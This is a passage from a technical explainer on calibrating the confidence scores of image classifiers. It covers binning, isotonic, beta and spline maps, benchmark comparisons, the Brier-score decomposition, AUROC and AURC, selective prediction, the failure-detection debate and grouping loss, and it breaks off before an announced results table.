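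However, its output jumps at the bin boundaries. In the example, a score of 0.899 becomes 0.80 and a score of 0.901 becomes 0.92. Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both become 0.92, even if labels scored 0.99 are right more often. Each output is also a noisy estimate of the bin's true accuracy. With 20 images in a bin and a true accuracy of 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09. For an empty bin, CalArena's implementation uses the overall frequency in the calibration set.

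Bayesian binning into quantiles computes the output under many equal-count binnings and averages the results, giving more weight to binnings that fit the calibration data well. Guo and colleagues found it about a thousand times slower than temperature scaling.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression maps scores to accuracies using the same curve that CORP draws. This curve has the smallest squared error on the calibration set among all curves that never fall as the score rises. For example, if five predictions in order of increasing score have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges the second and third and replaces their outcomes with the average, so the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

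The map is flat wherever it merges predictions, and it can be too extreme at the ends of the scale. In the example, it turns the two highest scores into 1, which means certainty, on the basis of only two images. If a later predicted label is given a confidence of 1 and is wrong, its negative log-likelihood is infinite.

Two variants reduce these effects. Centred isotonic regression assigns each block's accuracy to the block's mean score and draws straight lines between these points, which removes most of the flat stretches. If the first three scores above are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it maps 0.6 to 0.33 instead of 0.5. Venn-Abers calibration runs the fit twice for every new image, once with the image added as a correct prediction and once as a wrong one. For an image that scores higher than all five, the first fit gives p₁ = 1 and the second gives p₀ = 0.67. The standard formula for combining them,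 p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), gives 0.75, which is more sensible than 1 after so few images.

### Beta and spline calibration

Beta calibration extends Platt scaling for scores between 0 and 1:

$$g(p)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c)\bigr)}$$

Beta calibration assumes that the scores of correct and wrong predictions each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. It maps a score s to an accuracy whose log-odds are a ln(s) − b ln(1 − s) + c. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the logit, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves the scores unchanged. When a and b differ, the curve can bend by different amounts near 0 and near 1. A distance or a reconstruction loss must be converted to a score between 0 and 1 before it can be used as input.

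Spline calibration joins cubic curves into one smooth function g of the score s. The fit minimizes the error on the calibration set plus a penalty for bending, λ∫g″(s)²ds. A large λ pushes g towards a straight line, and a very small one lets it follow the noise. Another version sorts the predictions by score and fits the spline to the running total of correct ones, as a share of all predictions. This total is much less noisy than the individual outcomes, and its slope against the share of predictions counted so far is the accuracy at that point.

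### How flexible the map should be

A flexible map can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling multiplies the vector of logits by a fitted K × K matrix and adds a fitted offset for each class, so it has K(K+1) parameters. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, that is 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 calibration images. The ECE of their 110-layer ResNet rose from 16.5 to 25.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, it lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.6 to 1.0 percent.

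For histogram binning, Sun and colleagues worked out how flexibility should grow with the amount of data. They define the risk of a map as the average squared difference between its output and the true accuracy at each exact score:

$$R(g)=E\Bigl[\bigl(g(S)-P(\text{correct}\mid S)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

This risk is the sum of the calibration risk and the sharpness risk. The calibration risk measures how far each output is from the overall accuracy of the predictions that receive it. The sharpness risk measures how much the true accuracy varies among those predictions, which is information the map loses by giving them the same output.

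With n images in B equal-count bins, each bin holds n/B images, so the squared noise in its accuracy is roughly proportional to B/n. The range of true accuracies inside a bin shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so the sharpness risk shrinks with 1/B². Apart from logarithmic factors, the total is

$$R \approx c_1\frac{B}{n}+\frac{c_2}{B^2}$$

and it is smallest at B = (2c₂n/c₁)^(1/3). This is the cube-root rule from the previous section, and under it the risk falls to a quarter when there are eight times as many images. The derivation covers two-class problems and assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises and does not change too abruptly.

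In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that calibration risk grew with the number of bins B as B^0.93 and fell with n^0.97, while sharpness risk fell with B^1.75. These exponents are close to the predicted values of 1, 1 and 2. The total risk changed little around the best B, so using a moderately wrong number of bins does limited harm.

A map with a fixed formula can be fitted accurately with less data if the formula is right. Kumar and colleagues proposed fitting such a map first and then binning its outputs. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the true curve belongs to the chosen family, the risk of this hybrid can fall almost in inverse proportion to the number of images, so eight times as many images can cut it to about an eighth. If the true curve lies outside the family, part of the error remains no matter how many images are added, as with the single temperature above. This suggests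 using a one- or two-parameter map with a few hundred labelled images and a more flexible one with many thousands, especially if the curve after the simple fit still bends away from the diagonal.

### Guo and colleagues' comparison of 2017

Temperature scaling owes its popularity to the experiments of Guo and colleagues. These are some of their results for image classifiers, as ECE in percent with 15 equal-width bins:

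| Data set | Network | No map | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.35 |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 4.52 | 5.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |

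Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image tasks, but in their results it had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks. They also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate factor and offset for each class, and found that the fitted factors were nearly equal, so a single factor captured most of the miscalibration in these networks.

The comparison was less fair to binning and isotonic regression. Guo and colleagues fitted both methods separately for each class and then rescaled the outputs to sum to 1, a procedure called one-versus-rest. On ImageNet, this meant fitting 1,000 maps on 25,000 images, about 25 per class. The procedure can also change the predicted label, and it often lowered accuracy in their experiments. Fitting a single map to the top score avoids both problems. Nixon and colleagues pooled the classes this way in the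 ImageNet experiment described earlier, where histogram binning lowered ECE considerably.

### PERFEX-I

All the maps so far use only the model's scores. *PERFEX-I* (Eker, Adhikari and van Rooij, 2024) instead uses the activations of the network's last layer, reduced to fewer features. A decision tree sorts images into groups through a series of tests on these features, and each image's confidence score is based on how well the classifier performs in its group. This is a form of binning where the bins are regions of the network's internal representation.

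The method comes from *PERFEX* (2022), which applied such trees to classifiers of tabular data. In one example, a random forest trained on a data set about abalone had an overall precision of 52 percent, but PERFEX's tree divided its predictions into six groups with precisions ranging from 34 to 75 percent.

On ImageNet, PERFEX-I lowered ECE from 6.83 to 1.71 percent for a ResNet50 and from 8.84 to 1.44 percent for Swin-B, a vision transformer. Eker and colleagues describe this as on par with temperature scaling and deep ensembles, so the extra work is justified only if the groups themselves are useful. Developers can look through the images in a low-accuracy group and may find a common reason for the errors. For a vehicle's camera, such a group might consist of images of backlit pedestrians.

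### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks often need their confidence scores raised rather than lowered. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six ImageNet classifiers and found that the three most recent, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 percent of images but had an ECE of 9.4 percent. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images, reduced its ECE to 1.6 percent. It reduced the ECE of an older vision transformer from 3.8 to 2.1 percent.

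Isotonic regression and splines did better than temperature scaling for all six networks. But on four sets of medical images, the most reliable methods were temperature scaling and its ensemble version. Hekler and colleagues suspect that methods developed on natural images do not carry over well to medical ones. Overfitting is a simpler explanation for the breast ultrasound set, which has only 780 images in total, but it is an unlikely explanation for the retinal scans, which number more than 109,000.

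CalArena is a much larger comparison and ranks the maps by how much they lower the Brier score. Berta and colleagues chose this measure because a map's only input is the classifier's output, so images with identical outputs get identical results. Any improvement in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration, and if a map merges scores that should have stayed separate, the Brier score gets worse. ECE does not measure that loss. In the benchmark, binning methods ranked well by ECE with 15 bins but often worsened the Brier score.

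Smooth maps did best overall. On two-class problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logit and beta calibration had the best average ranks, followed by spline calibration. Centred isotonic regression also beat ordinary isotonic regression, which has flat stretches. With several classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It has as many parameters as matrix scaling but penalises large parameter values, with a penalty that depends on the number of images and classes. A map with many parameters can therefore work well if the penalty suits the data. Histogram binning may have been disadvantaged because Berta and colleagues aimed for ten bins whatever the size of the calibration set.

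CalArena's ImageNet results seem to contradict those of Hekler and colleagues. Across CalArena's eight ImageNet networks, ensemble temperature scaling ranked first, and isotonic regression did worse than leaving the scores unchanged. Most of the disagreement is probably due to how isotonic regression was fitted. Berta and colleagues fitted it one-versus-rest in CalArena, with 1,000 separate functions, while Hekler and colleagues fitted a single function to the pooled scores of all classes. CalArena therefore provides little evidence against a single isotonic map for the top score, which is all that top-label calibration needs. Also, only 41 of its experiments involve image classifiers, and methods rank higher for calibrating the whole vector of probabilities.

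### Training choices that change the scores

Training affects the scores that the map receives. Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 1. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the true class and 0.033 for each of the others, so raising the top score above 0.933 on a training image increases the loss. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss −ln p, where p is the score for the true class, by (1−p)^γ, so images with a high p count less. With γ = 2, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only about 0.001, against 0.095 without the factor. Both methods discourage very high scores and can leave a network underconfident, in which case the fitted temperature is below 1. Other methods add a differentiable estimate of the calibration error, or a penalty on overconfident outputs, to the training loss.

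More familiar settings also affect calibration. Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew with the depth and width of a network, and that it kept falling as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the value that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have established the causes. Hekler and colleagues list regularisation and data augmentation among the possible reasons why recent networks are underconfident, but do not separate their effects. Any of these choices can move the curve up or down, so a map fitted to one version of a network may be wrong for the next. Developers should therefore refit the map after every retraining.

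## Calibration and discrimination

A calibration map corrects scores that are too high or too low, but scores can have other faults. Suppose a classifier labels 90 percent of images correctly, and we score its labels in two ways. Score A is 0.9 for every image. Score B is 0.6 when the label is right and 0.5 when it is wrong.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after the best possible map |
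|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.41 | 1 | 0.169 | 0 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to find the wrong labels, because it gives them the same score as the right ones. Score B gives 0.6 to the right labels, which is 0.4 too low, and 0.5 to the wrong ones, which is 0.5 too high. Since 90% of the labels are right, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. A map that turns 0.6 into 1 and 0.5 into 0 corrects B completely. No map can make A separate right labels from wrong ones, because a map gives equal scores equal outputs. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, which B has and A lacks.

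### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of correct predictions that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect ones, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

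$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{correct}}>S_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{correct}}=S_{\text{wrong}})$$

The 1,000 images used earlier to draw a calibration curve include 778 correct labels and 222 wrong ones, which makes 172,716 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. If images in the same bin count as tied, the correct label scores higher in 112,519 pairs and ties in 31,328. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it applies equally to softmax scores, distances and competency scores.

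### The Brier score and its decomposition

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score S and the outcome Y, depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a short derivation separates the two. Write C for the accuracy at a given score, P(Y = 1 | S), and split the difference Y − S into (Y − C) + (C − S). Squaring and averaging gives

$$E[(Y-S)^2]=E[(Y-C)^2]+2\,E[(Y-C)(C-S)]+E[(C-S)^2]$$

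The middle term is zero, because at any fixed score C − S is a constant and Y − C averages zero. The same argument with the overall accuracy in place of S shows that Var(Y) = E[(Y − C)²] + Var(C). Substituting this into the first equation gives the decomposition that Sun and colleagues use:

$$\underbrace{E[(Y-S)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{outcome variance}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(C)}_{\text{sharpness}}+\underbrace{E[(C-S)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

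For a classifier with accuracy a, the outcome variance is a(1 − a), which is the Brier score it would get by giving every image a confidence of a. Sharpness, also called resolution, measures how much accuracy varies between confidence scores. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy at that score.

Both scores in the opening example have an outcome variance of 0.09. Score A has no sharpness and no miscalibration, so its Brier score is also 0.09. Score B has the greatest possible sharpness, 0.09, which cancels the outcome variance, so its Brier score equals its miscalibration, 0.169.

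Real scores fall between these extremes. When each of the 1,000 images is given the mean score of its bin, the Brier score decomposes as 0.173 − 0.024 + 0.004 = 0.153. A perfect calibration map would remove only the 0.004. Most of this classifier's Brier score arises because correct and wrong labels have similar scores.

Comparing two classifiers this way requires care because the outcome is whether the label is correct, so its variance depends on the classifier. A classifier that is always wrong has zero outcome variance, and if it gives every label it predicts a score of 0, its top-label Brier score is perfect.

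### Refinement error

The refinement error, E[(Y − C)²], is the part of the Brier score that no calibration map can remove. It equals the outcome variance minus the sharpness. The outcome variance is constant for a fixed classifier and data set, so any increase in sharpness lowers the refinement error by the same amount. In the example of 1,000 images, the refinement error is 0.149.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same split into refinement error and calibration error exists for every proper loss. A loss is proper if stating the true probability minimises its expected value. The Brier score is proper because, if the true chance is q, a score of s has an expected Brier score of (s − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at s = q. The negative log-likelihood is also proper. The refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any map of the model's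 outputs can reach, and the calibration error is the difference between the current loss and that minimum. Fitting a map and measuring the loss before and after therefore gives an estimate of both.

Some refinement error is unavoidable, because even the best classifier can't predict every label from the image. The rest is grouping loss, which arises when images with different chances of being classified correctly receive the same score.

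### Which maps change the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. The map preserves the order of the scores and any ties, so every pair of a correct and a wrong prediction counts the same as before. Platt scaling with a positive slope is such a map. For distances, where a larger value should mean lower confidence, the fitted slope is negative. This reverses the order and turns an AUROC of 0.2, for example, into 0.8.

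Maps that merge scores can raise or lower AUROC. If histogram binning turns both 0.91 and 0.99 into 0.92, a wrong label at 0.91 and a correct one at 0.99 become tied, and the pair counts as a half instead of one. Isotonic regression merges scores where accuracy falls as the score rises, which can raise AUROC. In the earlier example with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, the correct label scores higher in five of six pairs. Merging ties the remaining pair and raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92, though only on the images used to fit the map.

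Rounding also merges scores. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that a vision transformer's softmax scores on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.949 when computed with 64-bit numbers, but only about 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. Many scores were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1. With 32 bits, the rounding moves a score by less than a millionth, so a calibration curve would look the same. Computing the softmax in 64 bits, or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax, fixes the problem.

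As Sun and colleagues note, a map that reorders scores without merging any preserves sharpness, but it may change AUROC. Sharpness depends on how much information the scores contain, regardless of their order, while a high AUROC also requires higher scores to go with higher accuracy.

### Temperature scaling can reorder images

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes within an image, but with three or more classes it can change the order of the images. Write d_j for the amount by which the top logit exceeds the logit of class j. The top score at temperature T is then

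$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne \text{top}}\exp(-d_j/T)}$$

With two classes the sum has a single term, so the image with the larger lead always scores higher. With three classes the order can depend on T:

| Logits | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

At T = 1, the score depends mostly on the top class's lead over the second-highest class, which is 3 for the first image and 2 for the second. At T = 4, the number of classes close behind the top one matters more. The first image has two such classes, while the second has only one because its third class is still too far behind to affect the score much.

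*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the ranking of three images changes with the temperature T: A, B, C at T = 1; B, A, C at T = 0.3; and A, C, B at T = 3. Reordering can be useful. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) concerns sets of labels that contain the true one with a guaranteed probability, and temperature scaling made these sets smaller in its experiments. This suggests that scaling improved the order of label probabilities across images, though not necessarily the order of the top scores.

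*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that temperature scaling can improve the ranking only for a vanishingly small set of inputs, those for which the sums in the formula are equal at the fitted temperature. That condition seems too narrow. The sums are equal at the temperature where two images swap ranks, and any pair that swaps once between T = 1 and the fitted temperature ends up in a new order. How much this matters for a given network has to be measured.

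Berta and colleagues write that temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged. They mean the refinement of the whole vector of class probabilities, so this does not contradict the table above. Scaling the vector loses no information, because the original vector can be recovered from the scaled one if T is known. It cannot be recovered from the top score alone.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means accepting a label only if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstaining, for example by asking a person or relying on another sensor. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error among the accepted labels but leaves fewer of them. For the 1,000 images the trade-off is as follows:

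| Threshold | Share accepted | Error among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 22.2% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 19.1% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 15.9% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 11.7% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 8.0% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one gives the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among accepted predictions and coverage is the share accepted. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.55 on score B accepts 90 percent of the labels with no errors. Score A is the same for every label, so any threshold accepts all of them or none, and accepting a random subset leaves the error rate at 10 percent at any coverage.

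The area under this curve, AURC, is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Even a perfect ranking can't bring it to zero, because full coverage includes every wrong prediction. For a classifier with 90 percent accuracy, the minimum is about 0.005. Some papers subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which isolates the quality of the ranking.

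Someone who can tolerate an error rate of 12 percent would choose a threshold of 0.8 from the table. Choosing it this way requires labelled images but not calibrated scores, since squaring every score and threshold would accept the same images. The threshold still needs a margin for chance, because with 650 accepted images the 95 percent interval around 11.7 percent runs from about 9 to 14 percent.

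### When the number itself matters

Ranking is enough to select a fixed share of the images, such as the 5 percent with the lowest scores for human review. It is also enough for a single fixed threshold that can be tuned on labelled data. The value of the score matters when someone has to weigh the chance of an error against the consequences, especially if these vary, or combine the score with evidence from another sensor.

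Suppose a wrong label costs $100 and a human check costs $5 and always finds the right label. Accepting a label that has probability p of being correct has an expected cost of $100 × (1 − p), so checking is cheaper whenever p is below 0.95. In the example of 1,000 images, the 450 highest-scoring labels have a mean score of 0.97, but only 92 percent of them are right. If all 450 have a score of exactly 0.97, software that treats the score as the probability of being correct accepts them, and the 36 errors cost $3,600. Checking all of them would cost $2,250. A calibration map that turns 0.97 into 0.92 would lead the software to have them checked, without changing the ranking.

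If a wrong label costs only $40, checking pays only when p, the probability that the label is correct, is below 0.875. The software should accept labels at or above that threshold. When the scores are calibrated, a different cost only requires changing the threshold in the rule. With uncalibrated scores, someone would need to use the labelled data to find a new threshold for each cost, which amounts to estimating the accuracy at different scores, as calibration does.

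### The dispute over failure detection

A natural use of confidence scores is failure detection, also called failure prediction, which means finding a classifier's wrong labels by their low scores. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods that improve calibration also help with this. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They compared standard training with five methods known to improve calibration, including label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

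The methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 4.14 to 2.97 percent, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60 percent. But AUROC got worse for all five methods. The table gives results for this network, with AURC as a percentage. The last column shows the share of wrong labels a user would accept at a threshold that keeps 95 percent of the correct ones.

| Training method | AUROC | AURC | Wrong labels accepted |
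|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.99% | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.51% | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.45% | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.07% | 45.9% |
| CS-KD (similar outputs within a class) | 0.859 | 1.80% | 44.0% |
| L1 (penalty on large logits) | 0.872 | 1.42% | 45.7% |
| Flat minima | 0.938 | 0.56% | 39.5% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to these methods lowering all scores, including those of correct labels. With label smoothing, the scores of correct and wrong labels overlapped more than before. They add that calibration and failure detection conflict, because a calibrated score of 0.8 requires one wrong label for every four correct ones, while an ideal failure detector never gives correct and wrong labels the same score.

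However, the damage depends on the threshold. Mixup had a worse AUROC than standard training, but fewer wrong labels passed at the threshold in the last column. The same was true of the other three networks on CIFAR-10, though for DenseNet the difference was only 0.3 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. A user who wants to keep nearly all correct labels might still prefer mixup.

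These experiments are also better evidence about training methods than about calibration maps. Label smoothing produces a different network with different scores, while a strictly increasing map of the top score can't change the ranking. Zhu and colleagues tested only one map, temperature scaling, which made failure detection slightly worse when fitted on held-out images. Even the temperature that worked best on the test images improved failure detection negligibly, so any reordering did little to help these networks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm from a wider range of calibration methods and from methods for detecting OOD inputs.

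The "flat minima" row gives the results for Zhu and colleagues' own method, which show that calibration and ranking can improve together. The method averages the network's weights over the later part of training and trains against small worst-case changes to them, so that the final weights can change a little without increasing the loss much. ECE fell to 0.50 percent. But one property can improve while the other worsens. On CIFAR-100, weight averaging alone raised the AUROC of a WideResNet from 0.878 to 0.892 but also raised its ECE from 7.2 to 7.6 percent.

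Jaeger and colleagues object to judging failure detection by calibration because they consider calibrating scores and ranking them to be independent tasks. They also object to AUROC because it is computed on each classifier's own errors, which differ between classifiers. For example, a classifier might make ten errors, each scoring lower than 70 percent of its correct labels. If a new training method adds ten obvious errors that score lower than every correct label, AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.85, even though the classifier now makes twice as many errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, which takes the extra errors into account.

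ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate the softmax score of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than softmax scores averaged over dropout samples. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower (better), at 0.52 percent against ConfidNet's 0.53 percent on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 percent against 7.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

The full benchmark covered twelve scores for convolutional networks and nine for vision transformers. None of the more elaborate methods beat the plain softmax score or its dropout average across all the kinds of failure tested. Since the benchmark compares scores by AURC, which doesn't depend on their values, only on how they rank predictions, it can't show whether calibration is useful for anything other than ranking. A well-calibrated score can still rank predictions less well. For vision transformers, a score based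 on the distance from the training data was competitively calibrated, but its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 2.1 percent, against 1.4 percent for the softmax score.

The case for calibration is based on decisions with costs. Berta and colleagues cite a result by Grünwald and Dawid that if someone always takes the best action according to the stated probabilities, the resulting loss is a proper loss. It therefore has a calibration part as well as a refinement part, and ignoring the calibration part can cost money, as in the example with human checks. Jaeger and colleagues don't deny that calibration has uses, and they recommend treating it as a separate task. The two positions are compatible, because calibration adds nothing for a fixed threshold tuned on labelled data, but a system whose costs change between situations needs both a good ranking and calibrated scores.

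### Reporting calibration with a proper loss

Chidambaram and Ge worry about the opposite mistake, judging a map by calibration alone. Many papers report only accuracy and ECE, and a constant score like A does well on both. In their ImageNet experiment, a constant score brought ECE close to zero but raised the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.220. They accept that AUROC would also expose a constant score, but prefer proper losses because these assess all the class probabilities.

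They recommend choosing a proper loss first and then reporting it together with the calibration error that forms part of it. For the Brier score, this error is the average squared gap. The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which don't form part of the loss in this way. They also propose drawing a band around the calibration curve. Its width at each score is the part of the loss that top-label miscalibration doesn't explain. A second curve shows how many predictions have each score. In this plot, a constant score appears as a single point on the diagonal with a very wide band.

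The loss should cover all classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top label a score just above 0.001 and is always wrong. The Brier score for the top label alone is about 0.000001, which looks excellent. Adding up the squared errors over all classes gives about 0.999.

### Refine first, then calibrate

If a calibration map can remove miscalibration after training, training can be focused on refinement. Berta and colleagues apply this idea to early stopping, the practice of keeping the version of a network that had the lowest loss on validation images. They found that calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minimum at different times. Late in training, a network can become more overconfident while still getting better at telling the classes apart. The version with the lowest total loss is then a compromise that minimizes neither error.

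Their alternative is to fit a temperature after every pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test loss considerably, and using the new rule lowered it further. Choosing the version by validation accuracy gave less consistent results.

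They also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets with two kinds of neural network and with boosted decision trees. It lowered the loss on most datasets with at least 10,000 samples, but results on small or easy datasets were noisy. Small datasets have few validation samples, and the same samples were used to choose the settings, the stopping point and the temperature.

The improvement in refinement may not carry over to failure detection. Zhu and colleagues observed that late in training, the accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 kept rising while the AUROC for separating its correct predictions from its wrong ones fell. This may be because further training corrects the easy errors first and leaves those that look most like correct predictions. A team that wants to use the scores to decide when to abstain should therefore also compare AURC before choosing which version of the network to keep.

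## What a calibration curve guarantees and what it leaves open

If a calibration curve lies on the diagonal at a score of 0.9, the classifier will be right on about 90 percent of the images with scores near 0.9 in a large new sample from the population that supplied the test images. The sampling error in that figure depends on how many test images had such scores. The curve does not guarantee that the label of any particular image scored 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being right.

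Write a_b for the true accuracy in bin b, P(prediction correct | S in bin b), and â_b for the accuracy observed on the test images. If the images are independent draws from one population, the guarantee has the form

$$P\bigl(|\hat a_b-a_b|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every bin } b\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over the draw of test images, and δ is the chance that the claim fails because the sample was unrepresentative. The margin ε shrinks as the number of images in each bin grows. The formula constrains only the average over each bin, so it does not determine the classifier's accuracy on a single image, on a group of images within a bin, or on images from another population.

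### One score, two accuracies

Suppose half the images with a score of 0.9 show daytime scenes and half show night scenes. The classifier labels 99 percent of the daytime images correctly and 81 percent of the night images. The average accuracy is 90 percent, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal. But the score implies an error rate of 10 percent, while the real rate is 1 percent by day and 19 percent at night. More test images would not reveal the problem, because they would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

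The difference affects which images are worth checking. Suppose, as before, that a wrong label costs $100 and a human check costs $5. Software that uses only the score of 0.9 sends every image to a human, at $5 each. Software that also uses the time of day accepts the daytime labels, at an expected cost of $1 each, and sends only the night images to a human, which lowers the average cost to $3 per image.

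The 0.90 accuracy also depends on the mix of day and night images. If a fleet records 80 percent of its 0.9-scored images at night, the accuracy at that score is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.846, even though the classifier's accuracy is still 0.99 by day and 0.81 at night.

No method can give a useful guarantee for each single image without further assumptions. Two hypothetical cases show why. In the first, every label has a 50 percent chance of being right. In the second, the image fully determines whether its label is right, and half the labels are right, in no discernible pattern. If no image occurs twice, data from the two cases look the same. In the second case, each label's chance of being right is either 0 or 1, so a valid interval for that chance must contain 0 or 1. A method that can't tell the cases apart must give equally wide intervals in the first, where the true chance is always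 0.5. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, trace this result to Vovk and colleagues and to Barber, and note that the intervals can't shrink to zero width however much data one collects.

A second, independent label for each image can help distinguish the two worlds, because the two labels agree only half the time in the first and always in the second. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of labels and measure how much seeing the first improves its prediction of the second. If the model's probabilities already match the true ones, the first label doesn't improve the prediction. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people, this gave better estimates of how far the model's probabilities were from the true ones than several existing methods. The method is most useful for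 ambiguous images. If a frame plainly contains a person, two careful annotators will agree, and their agreement doesn't show which other frames the classifier will get wrong.

### Grouping loss

Write Q for the chance that the prediction on an image is correct given everything in the image, and C for the accuracy at that image's score. The grouping loss is the average squared difference between them:

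$$\mathrm{GL}=E\bigl[(Q-C)^2\bigr]$$

Grouping loss is the avoidable part of the refinement error from the previous section, and E[Q(1 − Q)] is the unavoidable part. For the day and night images, the refinement error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If only lighting affects accuracy, 0.0081 of this is grouping loss and 0.0819 is unavoidable. Even a grouping loss this small matters, because each image's chance of success differs from its score by the square root of the loss, 0.09.

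In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) suggests calling grouping loss "information gap loss", because it comes from information in the input that the score does not use. A calibration map that sees only the score can't reduce this loss, and one that merges scores with different accuracies increases it. Tasche reports that Kull and Flach, who introduced the term "grouping loss", advised training a new model to reduce it. A map that also uses other information, like the decision tree in PERFEX-I, could reduce it too.

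Grouping loss is hard to measure because Q cannot be observed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound on it. They run a network on labelled images and sort the images by top score into 15 equal-width bins. In each bin, they use half the images to fit a decision tree on the activations that feed the last layer, which divides the bin into regions with different accuracies. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If these accuracies differ within a bin, its images must have different chances of being classified correctly.

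In the day and night example, a tree that separated the two conditions perfectly would give region accuracies of 0.99 and 0.81 and recover the full loss of 0.0081. If 20 percent of the images in each region came from the other condition, the accuracies would be 0.954 and 0.846, and the estimate would fall to 0.0029. The method gives only a lower bound on the loss because it does not measure differences within a region.

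Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct the estimate in two ways. They subtract the spread in measured accuracies that chance alone would produce. They also fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variation within each bin, because the scores in a bin differ slightly. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when there were enough regions, while the uncorrected one was much too high.

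They applied the method to 27 networks trained on ImageNet. The test images came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, from ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as snow, and from ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives some of their results. Calibration loss is the miscalibration term of the Brier score, and the last two columns are lower bounds.

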